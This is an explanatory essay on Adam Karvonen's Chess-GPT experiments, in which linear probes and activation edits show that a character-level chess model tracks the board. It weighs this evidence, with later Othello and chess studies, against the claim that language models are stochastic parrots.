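# Adam Karvonen's chess experiments and the claim that language models are stochastic parrots

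## The stochastic-parrot claim and what Karvonen says against it

In early 2024, the machine-learning researcher Adam Karvonen published experiments on Chess-GPT, his name for a set of small language models he had trained only on written records of chess games. A language model is a neural network that continues text. It learns to do this through next-token prediction, in which the network receives part of a sequence and gives a probability to every symbol that might come next. The training program then adjusts the network to make the actual next symbol slightly more probable. Karvonen reported that his models had learned to work out which piece stood on which square, although the training text never shows a board. The result bears on a wider dispute about whether this kind of training can teach a network anything about the world a text describes, or only patterns in the text.

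Karvonen did this work as an independent researcher, using rented graphics cards. He described the first round of experiments as a Christmas break project. The work later became a paper at the Conference on Language Modeling.

### Two claims in one phrase

The best-known slogan on the sceptical side, "stochastic parrot", comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, including biased and badly documented training data. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They describe a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to the probabilities with which those forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". They also write that the text a language model produces has no communicative intent behind it and is not based on "any model of the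 world" or any idea of what the reader is thinking.

The stochastic-parrot claim contains two claims that need different kinds of evidence. One is that language models hold only surface statistics, meaning correlations among the symbols in a text, not facts about what the text describes. This claim is about the inside of a network, and an experiment could show it to be false. Bender and Gebru's paper supports it with cases in which models passed tests of understanding by exploiting "spurious cues". *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes one such case, in which BERT, a widely used language model of the time, did unexpectedly well on a test of argument comprehension. Its score fell to chance after two researchers added negated versions of the test items, so that particular words no longer gave the answer away.

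The other claim is that language models manipulate form without meaning, whatever goes on inside them. Bender and Koller argue for this from definitions. They take meaning to be a relation, M ⊆ E × I, which pairs each expression *e* with the communicative intents *i* that a speaker can use it to evoke. They define understanding as recovering *i* from *e*. In their view, a system that has only ever received expressions lacks the information to learn this, and more text does not help. They illustrate the argument with an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islanders and learns to predict their replies. It can pass for one of them in small talk. But when the other islander asks how to build a weapon out of sticks because a bear is chasing her, it cannot help, since it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. Bender explains the "stochastic parrot" slogan in much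 the same way in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, calling it "a way to make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding".

In *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the 2021 paper, Salvaggio (2026) calls the stochastic-parrot analogy "increasingly contested" and notes that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell both published updates on it in 2026.

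If a network given only lists of chess moves computes from them which piece stands where, and uses the result to choose its next symbol, then it has a world model, here meaning an internal representation of the state behind the text. The surface-statistics claim is false of any such network.

The no-meaning claim is harder to refute with a chess model, which has no communicative intent even if it represents the board internally. Bender and Koller also anticipated the objection that a network's internal representations might themselves count as meaning. They replied that such representations lack an interpretation, but readily granted that models learn "some reflection of meaning". A defender of the parrot metaphor could count an internal chessboard as such a reflection.

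Still, the chess experiments give some reason to doubt their premise that form alone carries too little information. One of their thought experiments imagines a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no inputs or outputs, which must then run a program. They consider the test absurdly unfair, because the form of the programs "does not include information on how to execute them". A chess transcript resembles a program because each move is an instruction, and carrying out the instructions produces the position. It doesn't matter that chess is abstract, since they allow intents to be about abstract things such as bank accounts and file systems. The comparison is imperfect, because every later move in a transcript has to be legal in the position that the earlier moves produced. The text is therefore full of indirect evidence about the board, whereas source code carries much less evidence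 of its own results. A successful chess model shows that form can be enough when the text is constrained this tightly by what it describes, but it doesn't show how far ordinary prose is constrained in that way.

### Why board games

Researchers can check whether a model correctly represents a board game because the complete state of the game is easy to write down. Nobody can write down the complete state of the world behind a newspaper article, so the same check is impossible there. Chess players record their games in PGN, a text notation in which a game might begin "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The first entry means that White moved a pawn to the square e4, but it omits that the pawn came from e2 and that e2 is now empty. "Nf3" means that a knight went to f3, without specifying which one. The reader has to work out these details from the rules and the earlier moves. Any chess program can compute the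 true position after every move, so a researcher can check the model's representation of all 64 squares.

The researcher compares that key with the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. The usual tool is a probe, a separately trained classifier that predicts a fact, such as which piece is on a given square, from the activations.

In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, his first post on the project, from January 2024, Karvonen places games between two extremes. Researchers had reverse-engineered models that sort a list, which is a toy task, but it is very hard to say what a large model represents while it continues a poem. Games are manageable and still interesting. He also avoided the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which had the rules built in and was designed to win. Karvonen (2024) explains in *Emergent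 World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that he gave his models no prior knowledge of chess to mimic the way language models learn from ordinary text.

### Othello-GPT and its caveat

The method came from Kenneth Li and colleagues, who had trained a language model on move sequences from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board and flip each other's. The model, Othello-GPT, learned to make legal moves without being told the rules. Li's team could recover the board from the model's activations, but only with non-linear probes, which are small neural networks. They failed with linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations. When the team edited the model's internal board, the model made moves that were legal on the edited board.

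The dependence on non-linear probes was a problem, because a powerful probe may compute the information itself rather than find it in the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of that worry in 2023. Li's probes had classified each square as black, white or empty. Nanda instead classified each square as empty, held by the player about to move, or held by the opponent, and a linear probe worked. According to Karvonen, Nanda guessed that linear probes had failed earlier because the model stores "mine" and "theirs", so a probe for colour has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is. A disc is black if either White is to move or the disc belongs to the player to move, but not both. A weighted sum cannot express that condition, but a small neural network can.

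All of this held for a model trained on synthetic games, which a program generated by picking legal moves at random. Li's team also trained a model on 132,921 games between people, but the same techniques gave poor results there. Karvonen called this "a major caveat" that might limit how far the finding applied to real systems. He pointed out that nobody can produce a training set of useful computer code by sampling at random from all possible code.

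The caveat matters for the parrot dispute because human writing is more like games between people than random games. In a random game, every legal move is equally likely, so a model can learn only the rules. In games between people, players' habits predict a lot, and a model might do well enough by learning those alone. If models developed an internal board only when trained on random games, a defender of the surface-statistics claim could accept the Othello result and still say that it had no bearing on language models.

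Karvonen instead hypothesized that 132,921 games were too few. He could test this with chess because billions of human games are available online.

### Chess-GPT

Karvonen trained two models on 16 million games from the public database of Lichess, a chess website. That is about 120 times as many games as the human Othello set contains. Both models use the GPT design, which passes the input through a stack of layers, and produce a list of 512 numbers after each layer. The smaller model has 8 layers and 25 million parameters (the adjustable weights that training sets), and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million. They process games one character at a time, using only the 32 characters needed to write PGN. The models started from random weights, and nobody gave them the rules or a picture of a board. The larger one took 38 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards.

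Karvonen had first considered fine-tuning existing open models such as Llama 7B but dropped the idea because of the cost. The experiment was probably better for it, because a model already trained on much of the internet would have had chess manuals and descriptions of positions in its training data, and a critic could have attributed an internal board to those.

The 8-layer model makes legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer model 99.8%. If errors were independent and a game took forty moves, the larger model would try at least one illegal move in about one game in thirteen. To measure strength, Karvonen played the models against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at its lowest setting, which he puts at roughly 1300 Elo. Counting a draw as half a win, the smaller model scored 46% and the larger 64%. By the usual Elo formula, the smaller model is about 30 points below Stockfish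 at that setting and the larger about 100 points above, so both play at a respectable amateur level.

Toshniwal and colleagues had already trained a language model to make legal chess moves in 2021, though they did not investigate its internal representations. Legal play alone does not show how a model produces its moves, and the simplest explanation is that it repeats games from its training data. Karvonen checked this with a random sample of 100 of his model's games. By the 10th turn (20 moves, counting both sides), every one of them differed from every game in the training set.

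This rules out recitation as an explanation for the later part of a game. It is weaker evidence against the parrot claim, because Bender and Gebru never said that models only recite, and a system that stitches fragments together will regularly produce new sequences. It is harder to explain why those sequences obey the rules in positions that are new to the model, where the legality of a move can depend on a piece that last moved thirty turns ago. Karvonen's paper suggests, as "a plausible answer", that the model keeps track of the board. He tested this idea with linear probes, which recovered the board with high accuracy. He then erased pieces from the activations, and the model's moves mostly fitted the altered position.

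### What Karvonen claims

In the January post, Karvonen wrote that the model "learns to compute the state of the board at any point" in the game in order to predict the next character better. He considered his findings strong, but said the evidence would be stronger if he had also tried editing the model's internal board. By March he had done so. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* (Karvonen, March 2024) is the boldest of the three texts. He wrote there that the experiments suggest Chess-GPT acquires "a deeper understanding of chess strategy and rules, rather than simply memorizing patterns". He also argued that the work is a further sign that language models in general "can develop a world model" when trained only on next-token prediction, and that what goes on inside them is "much more sophisticated" than surface-level statistics.

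The important word is "can". One model that builds an internal representation of the board is enough to refute the claim that next-token prediction never produces anything beyond surface statistics. It does not show that a given chatbot has a world model of, say, medicine, or how good that model would be. If "these models" means language models in general, the sentence about what goes on "inside these models" claims more than one chess experiment can support. In the paper, Karvonen more cautiously concludes that a language model "can develop a world model of complex systems such as chess", and adds that chess is a well-defined system of rules without the ambiguity of natural language.

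Karvonen does not present any of these texts as a reply to the parrot metaphor. Neither post uses the phrase "stochastic parrot", and the sceptics he names in the March post are critics of GPT-3 such as Douglas Hofstadter and Gary Marcus. In the paper, the phrase appears only in the reference list, in the title of Bender and Gebru's article. Karvonen cites that article for the view that the apparent competence of language models is deceptive and comes largely from "spurious surface statistics", and contrasts it with Sam Bowman's view that the models develop, to an extent, an internal representation of the world. He therefore addresses the claim about surface statistics but not the one about communicative intent, and he does not say in those words that he has refuted the stochastic-parrot claim.

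Karvonen does not seem to have revisited the question since. He doesn't use the phrase "stochastic parrot" in his replies to readers under the LessWrong version of *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, or in the shortened comments on his profile there, *All of Adam Karvonen's Comments + Replies*. As of November 2025, the comments on that page neither restate the chess claim nor withdraw it. Some of them are fairly critical of what language models can do. After testing several models on a basic manufacturing task in 2025, he wrote that moving from text and code to images is jarring, and that with images "I start to feel like Gary Marcus because the LLMs are so bad".

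## Reading and editing the board inside Chess-GPT

Karvonen's probe readings show that the position is present in Chess-GPT's activations, but only his edits can show that the network uses it.

### How the probe reads a square

After each layer, Chess-GPT has a list of 512 activations. A square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possible states. Karvonen's probe has a separate list of 512 weights for each state. It multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds up the products, which gives 13 scores. In matrix form the probe is *P* = softmax(*A* · *W*), where *A* is the list of activations and *W* is a 512 × 13 table of weights. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probe predicts the most probable state.

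Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games that Chess-GPT had never seen and tested them on another 10,000. He kept Chess-GPT's weights fixed throughout.

For each layer, Karvonen trained two groups of 64 probes, with one probe per square in each group. He trained one group on the moments just before White's moves (the full stop after each move number) and the other on the moments just before Black's (the space that precedes Black's move). He needed both groups because he used the "mine" and "yours" labels from Nanda's Othello work, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Within each group, "mine" always means the same colour, so a weighted sum is enough. When he instead trained one group on every move and labelled the pieces white or black, accuracy was only 86%.

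With the separate groups, the best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer model and 99.1% in the 8-layer model. In networks of the same design with random, untrained weights, the best probes reached about 75%. People still quote a figure of 99.2% from Karvonen's first post, but that was for a different model, trained on games played by Stockfish. The two models trained on Lichess games scored 98.6% and 98.0% in that post. He reran some of the experiments with larger samples for the paper.

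Accuracy peaked at layer 12 of the larger model and layer 6 of the smaller one. Karvonen had thought it would be most efficient to work out the board as early as possible and spend the remaining layers choosing a move. Instead, the larger model takes twice as many layers to compute a slightly more accurate representation of the board. In the first post, he guessed that the network calculates many things in parallel.

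### Whether the probe does the work itself

Critics could object that linear probes, like Li's non-linear ones, might compute the board themselves. Karvonen replies that a linear probe has too little capacity to do this. The position is not a weighted sum of the characters in the text, so if a weighted sum of the activations gives the position, the network must have done the non-linear computation.

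Linear probes fail when the network has not already computed the relevant feature in a suitable form. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that Li's linear probes on Othello-GPT never got below a 20% error rate, barely better than on an untrained network. Karvonen and several colleagues later trained linear probes on Chess-GPT to detect 15 strategic features of a position, such as forks, where one piece attacks two others at once. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports scores below 0.95 (out of 1) for six of the 15. They took this as a sign that Chess-GPT does not represent those features linearly, and left open whether it represents them at all. The low score on forks also suggests that linear probes cannot compute such features on their own.

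The second part of Karvonen's reply is a comparison with untrained networks. An untrained network still passes on information about the text in scrambled form, so the probe's 75% accuracy on it estimates what a probe can achieve without any help from the network's training. The figure is high because many squares are easy to guess. The middle of the board is often empty, and kings tend to stay near home. On average, the probe on the untrained 16-layer network gets about 16 of the 64 squares wrong per position, while the probe on the trained one gets about one square wrong in every four positions.

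Karvonen's paper does not include a control task, a further check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Karvonen's baseline uses the same task on a different network, while a control task keeps the network and replaces the correct labels with random ones, which only the probe itself could learn. The difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe found the property or exploited something else.

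The missing control is probably not a serious gap. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. Karvonen's probes also have only 6,656 weights per square, and he scored them on games not used to train them, so memorising positions would not have helped much.

Probes can also miss a representation that exists, because the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) probed a network trained on Sudoku. Probes for the digit in each cell reached only 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a given digit was present in a given row, column or box were perfectly accurate. A researcher who had tried only the first, more obvious kind would have concluded that the network represented the puzzle rather poorly.

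### Squares and whole positions

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of Karvonen's first post pointed out that getting 99.2% of squares right is consistent with getting only half of all positions entirely right, and asked whether he had checked. An error rate of 0.8% over 64 squares averages 64 × 0.008 = 0.51 wrong squares per board. Every faulty board has at least one wrong square, so at most 51% of boards can be faulty. At least 49% must therefore be entirely correct, which is just below the reader's 50%.

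The paper's 99.6% accuracy per square for the 16-layer model means an average of 0.26 wrong squares per board, so at least 74% of boards must be entirely correct. For the 8-layer model, at 99.1%, the minimum is 42%. The real shares are probably higher, because errors tend to come in groups. For example, a probe that puts a rook one square away from its true position gets two squares wrong. If every faulty board had exactly two wrong squares, 87% of the 16-layer model's boards would be entirely correct.

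Karvonen did not answer the question in the thread, and his paper gives no whole-board figure. So the claim that Chess-GPT tracks the whole board correctly at any given moment is less certain than the 99.6% figure suggests. That uncertainty is consistent with the model's 99.8% rate of legal moves, because the legality of most moves depends on only a few squares.

Empty squares also inflate accuracy averaged over the whole board, because they are easy to classify. For *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models, some on the same 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen had used. In the Lichess model trained only on next-token prediction, their probe got 97.0% of all squares right, but 91.8% of the squares that held a piece or that the probe labeled as occupied. The probes also became worse at locating pieces as games went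 on, while the growing number of empty squares kept the overall accuracy high.

This seems to affect Karvonen's probes less. He reports an F1 score for each kind of piece, which falls both when a probe misses pieces and when it reports pieces that aren't there. For the 16-layer model, every score is at least 0.983, where 1 is perfect. For the untrained network of the same size, the score is 0.82 for empty squares but under 0.5 for bishops. The easy squares therefore explain much of the untrained network's 75%, but not the trained model's result.

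Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, score whole positions, counting an answer as correct only if it gets all 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling rights and several other details right. But they train their networks directly to output the position. Their results cannot fill the gap in Karvonen's, because the dispute is about what a network learns without being shown a board.

### Erasing a pawn

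Even a perfect reading of the board would not show that the model uses it, because information can be present in a network's activations without affecting its output. Balogh and Jelasity cite Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 survey of probing for the point that probes mainly test whether and how a network encodes something, not how the network uses it. Karvonen cites the same survey for the remedy, an intervention, which means changing the activations while the model runs and observing the effect on its output.

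Karvonen began each test by having Chess-GPT choose its most likely next move. In his example, that move took a white pawn from c2 to c3. He then removed the c2 pawn from a copy of the board and tried to remove it from the model's internal representation of the board. The probe for c2 has a list of 512 weights for "my pawn", which is a direction in activation space. He scaled this list and subtracted it from the model's activations at several layers. He did not change the text of the game, so it still implied a pawn on c2.

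Karvonen erased a piece that the model was about to move because most other deletions would have proved nothing. If he had erased an idle rook in the corner, nearly all of the model's likely moves would have been legal with or without it.

Finally, he sampled five moves from the edited model and five from the unedited one in each of 5,000 positions, using the probabilities each model gave the moves. The table gives the percentage of moves that were legal on the real board and on the altered board, from which he had removed the piece.

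| Model | Real board, no edit | Real board, edited | Altered board, no edit | Altered board, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 99.9 | 85.4 | 40.5 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers | 99.8 | 81.8 | 41.0 | 90.4 |

Without the edit, about 59% of the model's moves are illegal on the altered board, typically because it moves the piece that is no longer there. The edit reduces this to 8% to 10%.

The subtraction might also produce this improvement just by making the model less likely to move that pawn, without removing the pawn from the model's representation of the board. The model would then pick another move, and most other moves are legal on both boards.

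If the edit only made the model less likely to move one piece, the edited model's moves would still be legal on the real board nearly 100% of the time. For the 16-layer model, the rate fell to 85.4%, which suggests the edit did more than that. Karvonen attributes the fall to moves onto squares that are occupied on the real board but free on the altered one. In his example, a queen on d3 could move to c2 once the edit removed the pawn there.

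Damage to the model's activations could also explain some of the fall, since a damaged model might make moves that are illegal on any board, but it can't explain all of it. 92.0% of the moves were legal on the altered board and only 85.4% on the real one, so at least 6.6%, or 1,650 of 25,000 moves, were legal on the altered board alone. For the 8-layer model the minimum is 8.6%. The unedited models hardly ever make a move that is illegal on the real board, so a preference for other pieces would not produce these moves. They make sense if the edit made the model represent the square as empty.

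### What the edit also disturbed

After the edit, the c2 pawn no longer appeared in the probes' output, but the other white pawns had also become less distinct. The strength of the subtraction needed careful tuning. If it was too weak, the model made the same illegal moves as before, and if it was too strong, the model produced random characters.

In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen says he cannot tell why the success rate stopped at 92%. His method might be too crude, or the model might have "a poor internal representation" of the board. Another test suggests that the method explains at least part of the shortfall. When he tried a range of edit strengths for each move and looked for one that worked, he could get legal moves about 98% of the time. That figure is an upper limit, because the edit had many attempts at each move.

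Karvonen also tried adding the probe's direction for an empty square when removing a pawn, but this made the results worse. That fits less neatly with the idea of a board made of 64 separate slots, where emptying a slot should mean removing "pawn" and adding "empty". A reader of his first post offered a possible reason for the blurred pawns, based on work on Othello, but Karvonen did not test it. The reader suggested that the model may represent configurations of several pieces as well as single pieces, so deleting one piece would disturb the patterns it belonged to.

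The edit's success also depended on which layer he changed. When he edited only one of the model's 8 layers, the highest success rate was 85.5%, at a middle layer. Editing the first layer lowered the rate from 41% with no edit to 7.7%. Editing the last layer had almost no effect, with a success rate of 42.5%.

### Later tests by other researchers

The closest replication is *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, by Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026). They trained a 12-layer model on 94 million Lichess games, in a notation that gives each move's starting and destination squares. Their best probes read 95% of squares correctly, which leaves about three wrong squares per board. This is clearly worse than Karvonen's result, perhaps because they trained the probes on activations from the ends of games.

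Their edits worked about as well as Karvonen's. Like him, they erased the piece the model was about to move, then measured how much of the model's probability went to continuations that were legal on the altered board. Over nearly 500,000 edits, the average was 88.8%, compared with 41.0% without an edit. This measure is a little more lenient than Karvonen's because this model predicts only one square at a time, which is half a move.

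Davis and colleagues also ran a control that Karvonen's paper lacks. When they pushed the activations as far as a probe edit does, but in a random direction, the model's first choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% after a probe edit. So the model's moves change because of the direction the probe supplies, not just the size of the edit.

One of their examples is the best evidence against the idea that the edit only discourages moving a piece. After 1.e4 d5, White's pawn on e4 can capture the black pawn on d5, and the model gave this capture 75.8% of its probability. The researchers then changed only Black's pawns inside the model, placing them on d7 and e5 so that the e4 pawn could neither capture nor advance. The model now gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn, which the edit had not touched, and 76% to moving the d2 pawn. This is one position, chosen for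 illustration, but the result is hard to explain unless the model computes White's options from where Black's pieces stand.

They tried the same deletions with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break activations down into many features without anyone specifying the features in advance. These edits scored 41%, compared with 41.0% for the unedited model. The improvement was statistically detectable but too small to matter. This is evidence against using sparse autoencoders for these edits, but not much evidence against the model having an internal board, because the simpler probes could edit the board in the same model.

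Davis and colleagues also report that the activations are more alike in pairs of games that reach the same position through different orders of moves than in random pairs, as one would expect if the network keeps track of the position and not only of the moves. I would be careful about relying on this result, because games that reach the same position usually share most of their moves anyway.

Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* treats the linear board as an established finding and proposes an algorithm that such a network might use to compute it.

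The main opposing result comes from Balogh and Jelasity, who conclude that the board their probes read has no causal role in most of their 24 models. They tested this with an opponent that always chose the legal move that would most confuse the probe. If the model relied on the board that the probe reads, confusing the probe should have led the model into illegal moves. This strategy often worked poorly, sometimes worse than letting the model choose its opponent's moves. They also calculated which small change to the model's activations would most improve the probe's reading of the board, and which would most improve the model's prediction of the next move. The two changes were almost at right angles in every model, as if the tasks were unrelated.

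These findings conflict less with Karvonen's than they seem to, because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. By then the network has little left to do except output its move, and Karvonen's own edits had no effect there either. In the preprint of their study, Davis and colleagues found that probes read the board best at layers 7 and 8 of 12, while edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. They argue that late edits fail because the network has already used the board. The board could therefore remain readable at the last layer without influencing anything.

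Another of Balogh and Jelasity's results is harder to explain this way. When their opponent provoked an illegal move, they checked it against the board that the probe read at that moment. In the Lichess model trained on next-token prediction, about 81% of these moves were illegal on the probe's board too. In those cases, the network had enough information about the position to rule the move out, but made it anyway. They also trained some models to report the board as well as predict moves. The probes on the Lichess versions became almost perfect, but the models were hardly any better at avoiding illegal moves.

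## Whether the board is tracked by rules of thumb or by one coherent method

A network can represent the complete board, in a form that probes can read and edits can change, without using one coherent method to compute it. An ordinary chess program updates the board with one general procedure that moves any piece from any square to any other. A network might instead combine thousands of narrow rules, each right in some situations and wrong in others, to determine what is on each square. Researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

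Some critics would not call a bag of heuristics a world model. A rule such as "after this move, that square usually changes hands" is still a correlation, and a network that uses such rules should fail in positions they don't cover. The main evidence that networks rely on such rules comes from Othello, and Karvonen helped produce it.

### The rules inside Othello-GPT

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* is an interim report that a user called jylin04 posted on the AI Alignment Forum in July 2024. Later papers credit it to Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager. They did the work in a training programme under Neel Nanda, a few months after Karvonen's chess paper. They wanted to know how Othello-GPT computes a board from the list of moves, and a set of legal moves from the board.

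Their best example of the first step is a single neuron (one unit of the network) in the second of the eight layers. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, it marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This rule makes sense because a disc on A4 often captures a line of discs to its right, which then belong to the player who has just moved. Another neuron, one layer earlier, blocks the rule unless B4 appears earlier in the list of moves. But the rule only checks that B4 and C4 are occupied, so it also fires in some positions where one of them should be "mine". In those cases the network takes longer to settle on the right board, and later layers correct the mistake. The rule also applies only to those squares, so the same pattern one row down needs its own rule.

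Probe readings taken layer by layer show the network's estimate for a square repeatedly rising and falling over the first five layers, as one would expect if the network combined many unreliable rules.

For the second step, Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that detect patterns on the board. A move in Othello is legal if a straight line of the opponent's discs runs from the empty square to one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns, between 15 and 18 for each square. They scored each neuron by F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the neuron's firings in which one of its patterns is on the board, and *R* is the share of boards with such a pattern on which the neuron fires. Over 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. In just three of the layers, the neurons that each support a single move covered 75.2% of the patterns at that threshold and 90.6% at a threshold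 of 0.9.

Switching off pattern neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move they support by 1.5% on average, and changed the probability of other squares by only 0.03%. In the last layer, switching them off raised the move's probability by 15%, so those neurons suppress moves. Lin's team also found "clock neurons", which respond to the move number regardless of the moves played. The move number is a useful shortcut because some squares, such as the corners, can't be legal in the first few moves and become more likely to be legal later.

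They concluded that Othello-GPT computes the board with "many independent decision rules that are localized to small parts of the board". They called this their best guess and wrote that they could not rule out a single succinct algorithm working alongside the rules.

Lin's team used probes that read the whole Othello board, and their evidence for fragmentation concerns the method that produces it. Yuan and Søgaard, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also recovered the board layout from all seven different language models they trained on Othello, with up to 99% accuracy. Journalists have sometimes overstated the fragmentation finding. In 2025, Quanta Magazine compared it to the blind men and the elephant, with researchers looking for a whole board and finding only scattered parts.

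### Whether a better method was available

A reader replied under the report that something like a bag of heuristics may be the best this kind of network can do. A person following a game from a list of moves updates the board after each move and starts the next update from the finished result. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT models, cannot do this. Suppose it finishes computing the board at layer 5. While processing move 20, it can use the finished board from move 19 only after layer 5, when it has already computed the board for move 20. Earlier layers can use only half-finished information about the past. In Othello, which discs a move flips depends on who owned them before, which depends on earlier flips. A component that computed the flips exactly would need its own past outputs as inputs, but they aren't available in time. The half-finished information it can use may take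 the form of rule-of-thumb judgments about what is probably true.

Karvonen agreed, and thought it plausible that Othello-GPT was already "somewhat close to optimal within the constraints of its architecture". Elsewhere in the discussion, he pointed out that the obvious algorithm needs up to 60 sequential steps, while the network has 8 layers to compute the board and choose a move. When another reader asked about a network that sees the board directly, he guessed that it would learn an exact algorithm.

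*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a theoretical result that transformers with few layers can represent any finite system of states and rules, which includes Othello. Having few layers therefore doesn't by itself rule out an exact method, though the result doesn't show that a network as small as Othello-GPT could hold one, or that training would produce one.

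Another commenter questioned the contrast between rules of thumb and a coherent method. When a processor runs a short compiled program for checking legal moves, it performs a long series of local checks. If those checks ran in parallel, as they must in a transformer, they would look like unrelated rules even though a few lines of code generated them all. On this view, the question is whether Othello-GPT's rules have a short common description. The A4 rule is some evidence that they don't, since it doesn't apply to other parts of the board, but it is only one rule.

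### Neurons that follow no short rule

Karvonen also co-wrote the follow-up, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). The paper tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, in which each prediction follows from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, where rules are most common, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The other 55% of neurons either follow longer rules or take part in computations that span many neurons.

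They then tested whether the model uses these rules. For each square, they picked two different patterns that make it legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off the neurons for one of them. Outside the middle 16 squares, this cut the move's probability to under a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the positions where that pattern applied, compared with 7.9% of the positions where only the other pattern applied. The neurons evidently do what their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of the positions where the switched-off pattern applied, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so Singh and colleagues infer that the model also uses mechanisms they haven't found. They also cite work by Jim Maar, who found circuits in Othello-GPT that carry changes of ownership across moves and do not consist of local rules. This is mild evidence against the idea that single-neuron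 rules are the whole method.

One side experiment in the paper supports the idea of a world model more than the rest does. The researchers trained a probe to read the board at layer 5, removed the directions it used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three options. That layer therefore has only one linear copy of the board, and however many rules the model uses, they seem to contribute to that same copy.

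These findings concern Othello, and there is some reason to expect chess to be different. The owner of an Othello disc depends on every flip it has been through. In a chess transcript, a square holds the last piece that landed there, unless that piece has since left, and the notation usually names the piece. A network could therefore work out much of the board by looking up the latest mention of each square, a short, general method that suits a transformer well. The hard part is working out which square each piece left. In a 2025 workshop paper on a GPT-2-style network trained on chess games in PGN, Mei considered the mechanism behind linear board representations still unknown. The bag-of-heuristics finding may therefore not apply to Chess-GPT, though Karvonen's chess experiments don't rule it out.

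### A stricter definition of a world model

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not Bender's co-author Margaret Mitchell) gives a careful sceptical reading in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025). She gathers several definitions of a world model, which require it to capture causes, to be abstract or compressed, and to be easy for its owner to use. She also borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table of stored answers comes lowest. You can use a map of the solar system to find which planet is nearest the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, to find where the planets will be tomorrow. Only with a simulator can you work out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier.

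Mitchell shared the worry about non-linear probes, so the first Othello paper did not impress her. Nanda's linear probes changed her mind, and she became more convinced after she and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she accepts that Othello-GPT's representation of the board is causal and relevant to its task, but doubts that it is abstract or efficient. If Lin's team is right, she argues, the network is less like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, than like Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted planetary positions by adding circles to circles. She thinks similar collections of rules may lie behind the chess results too, and concludes that claims of abstract world models in language models are "not yet supported by strong evidence".

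Part of this disagreement is about what "world model" means. If an internal board that guides the model's moves is enough, Chess-GPT has a world model however it computes that board. Mitchell requires more. Chess-GPT also does better on Andreas's scale than the epicycle comparison suggests, since Karvonen's edits in effect test what it would play if a pawn were missing, and its moves are mostly sensible. But the experimenter has to change the network's internal state to run this test.

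As an example of brittleness, she says that Othello-GPT could not easily adapt to a 10×10 board. That is true, but it is weak evidence because the network has no symbols for the extra squares, so it could not output a move there even if it had learned the rules perfectly. Unusual positions on an ordinary board are a fairer test.

### Predicting well without a coherent map

Vafa and colleagues designed tests of coherence that use only a model's outputs. They first show why counting legal moves is not enough, using a game in which players drop discs into a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows. A move is legal if the column isn't full. A model that gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever the position, will name a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns almost never fill up.

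Their tests therefore compare longer continuations. A model "accepts" a continuation if it assigns every step a probability above a small threshold. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the model should accept the same continuations after both, and any difference is a compression error. If the sequences lead to different positions, some continuations are legal after one but not the other, and the model should accept them only where they are legal. The model that ignores the columns scores zero for recall on this second test because it never distinguishes between positions.

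Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models chose a valid turn almost every time and usually found the shortest route, and their activations seemed to encode the taxi's location. Yet the street map implied by their outputs had impossible streets and flyovers crossing other streets, and their route-finding broke down when the researchers forced detours.

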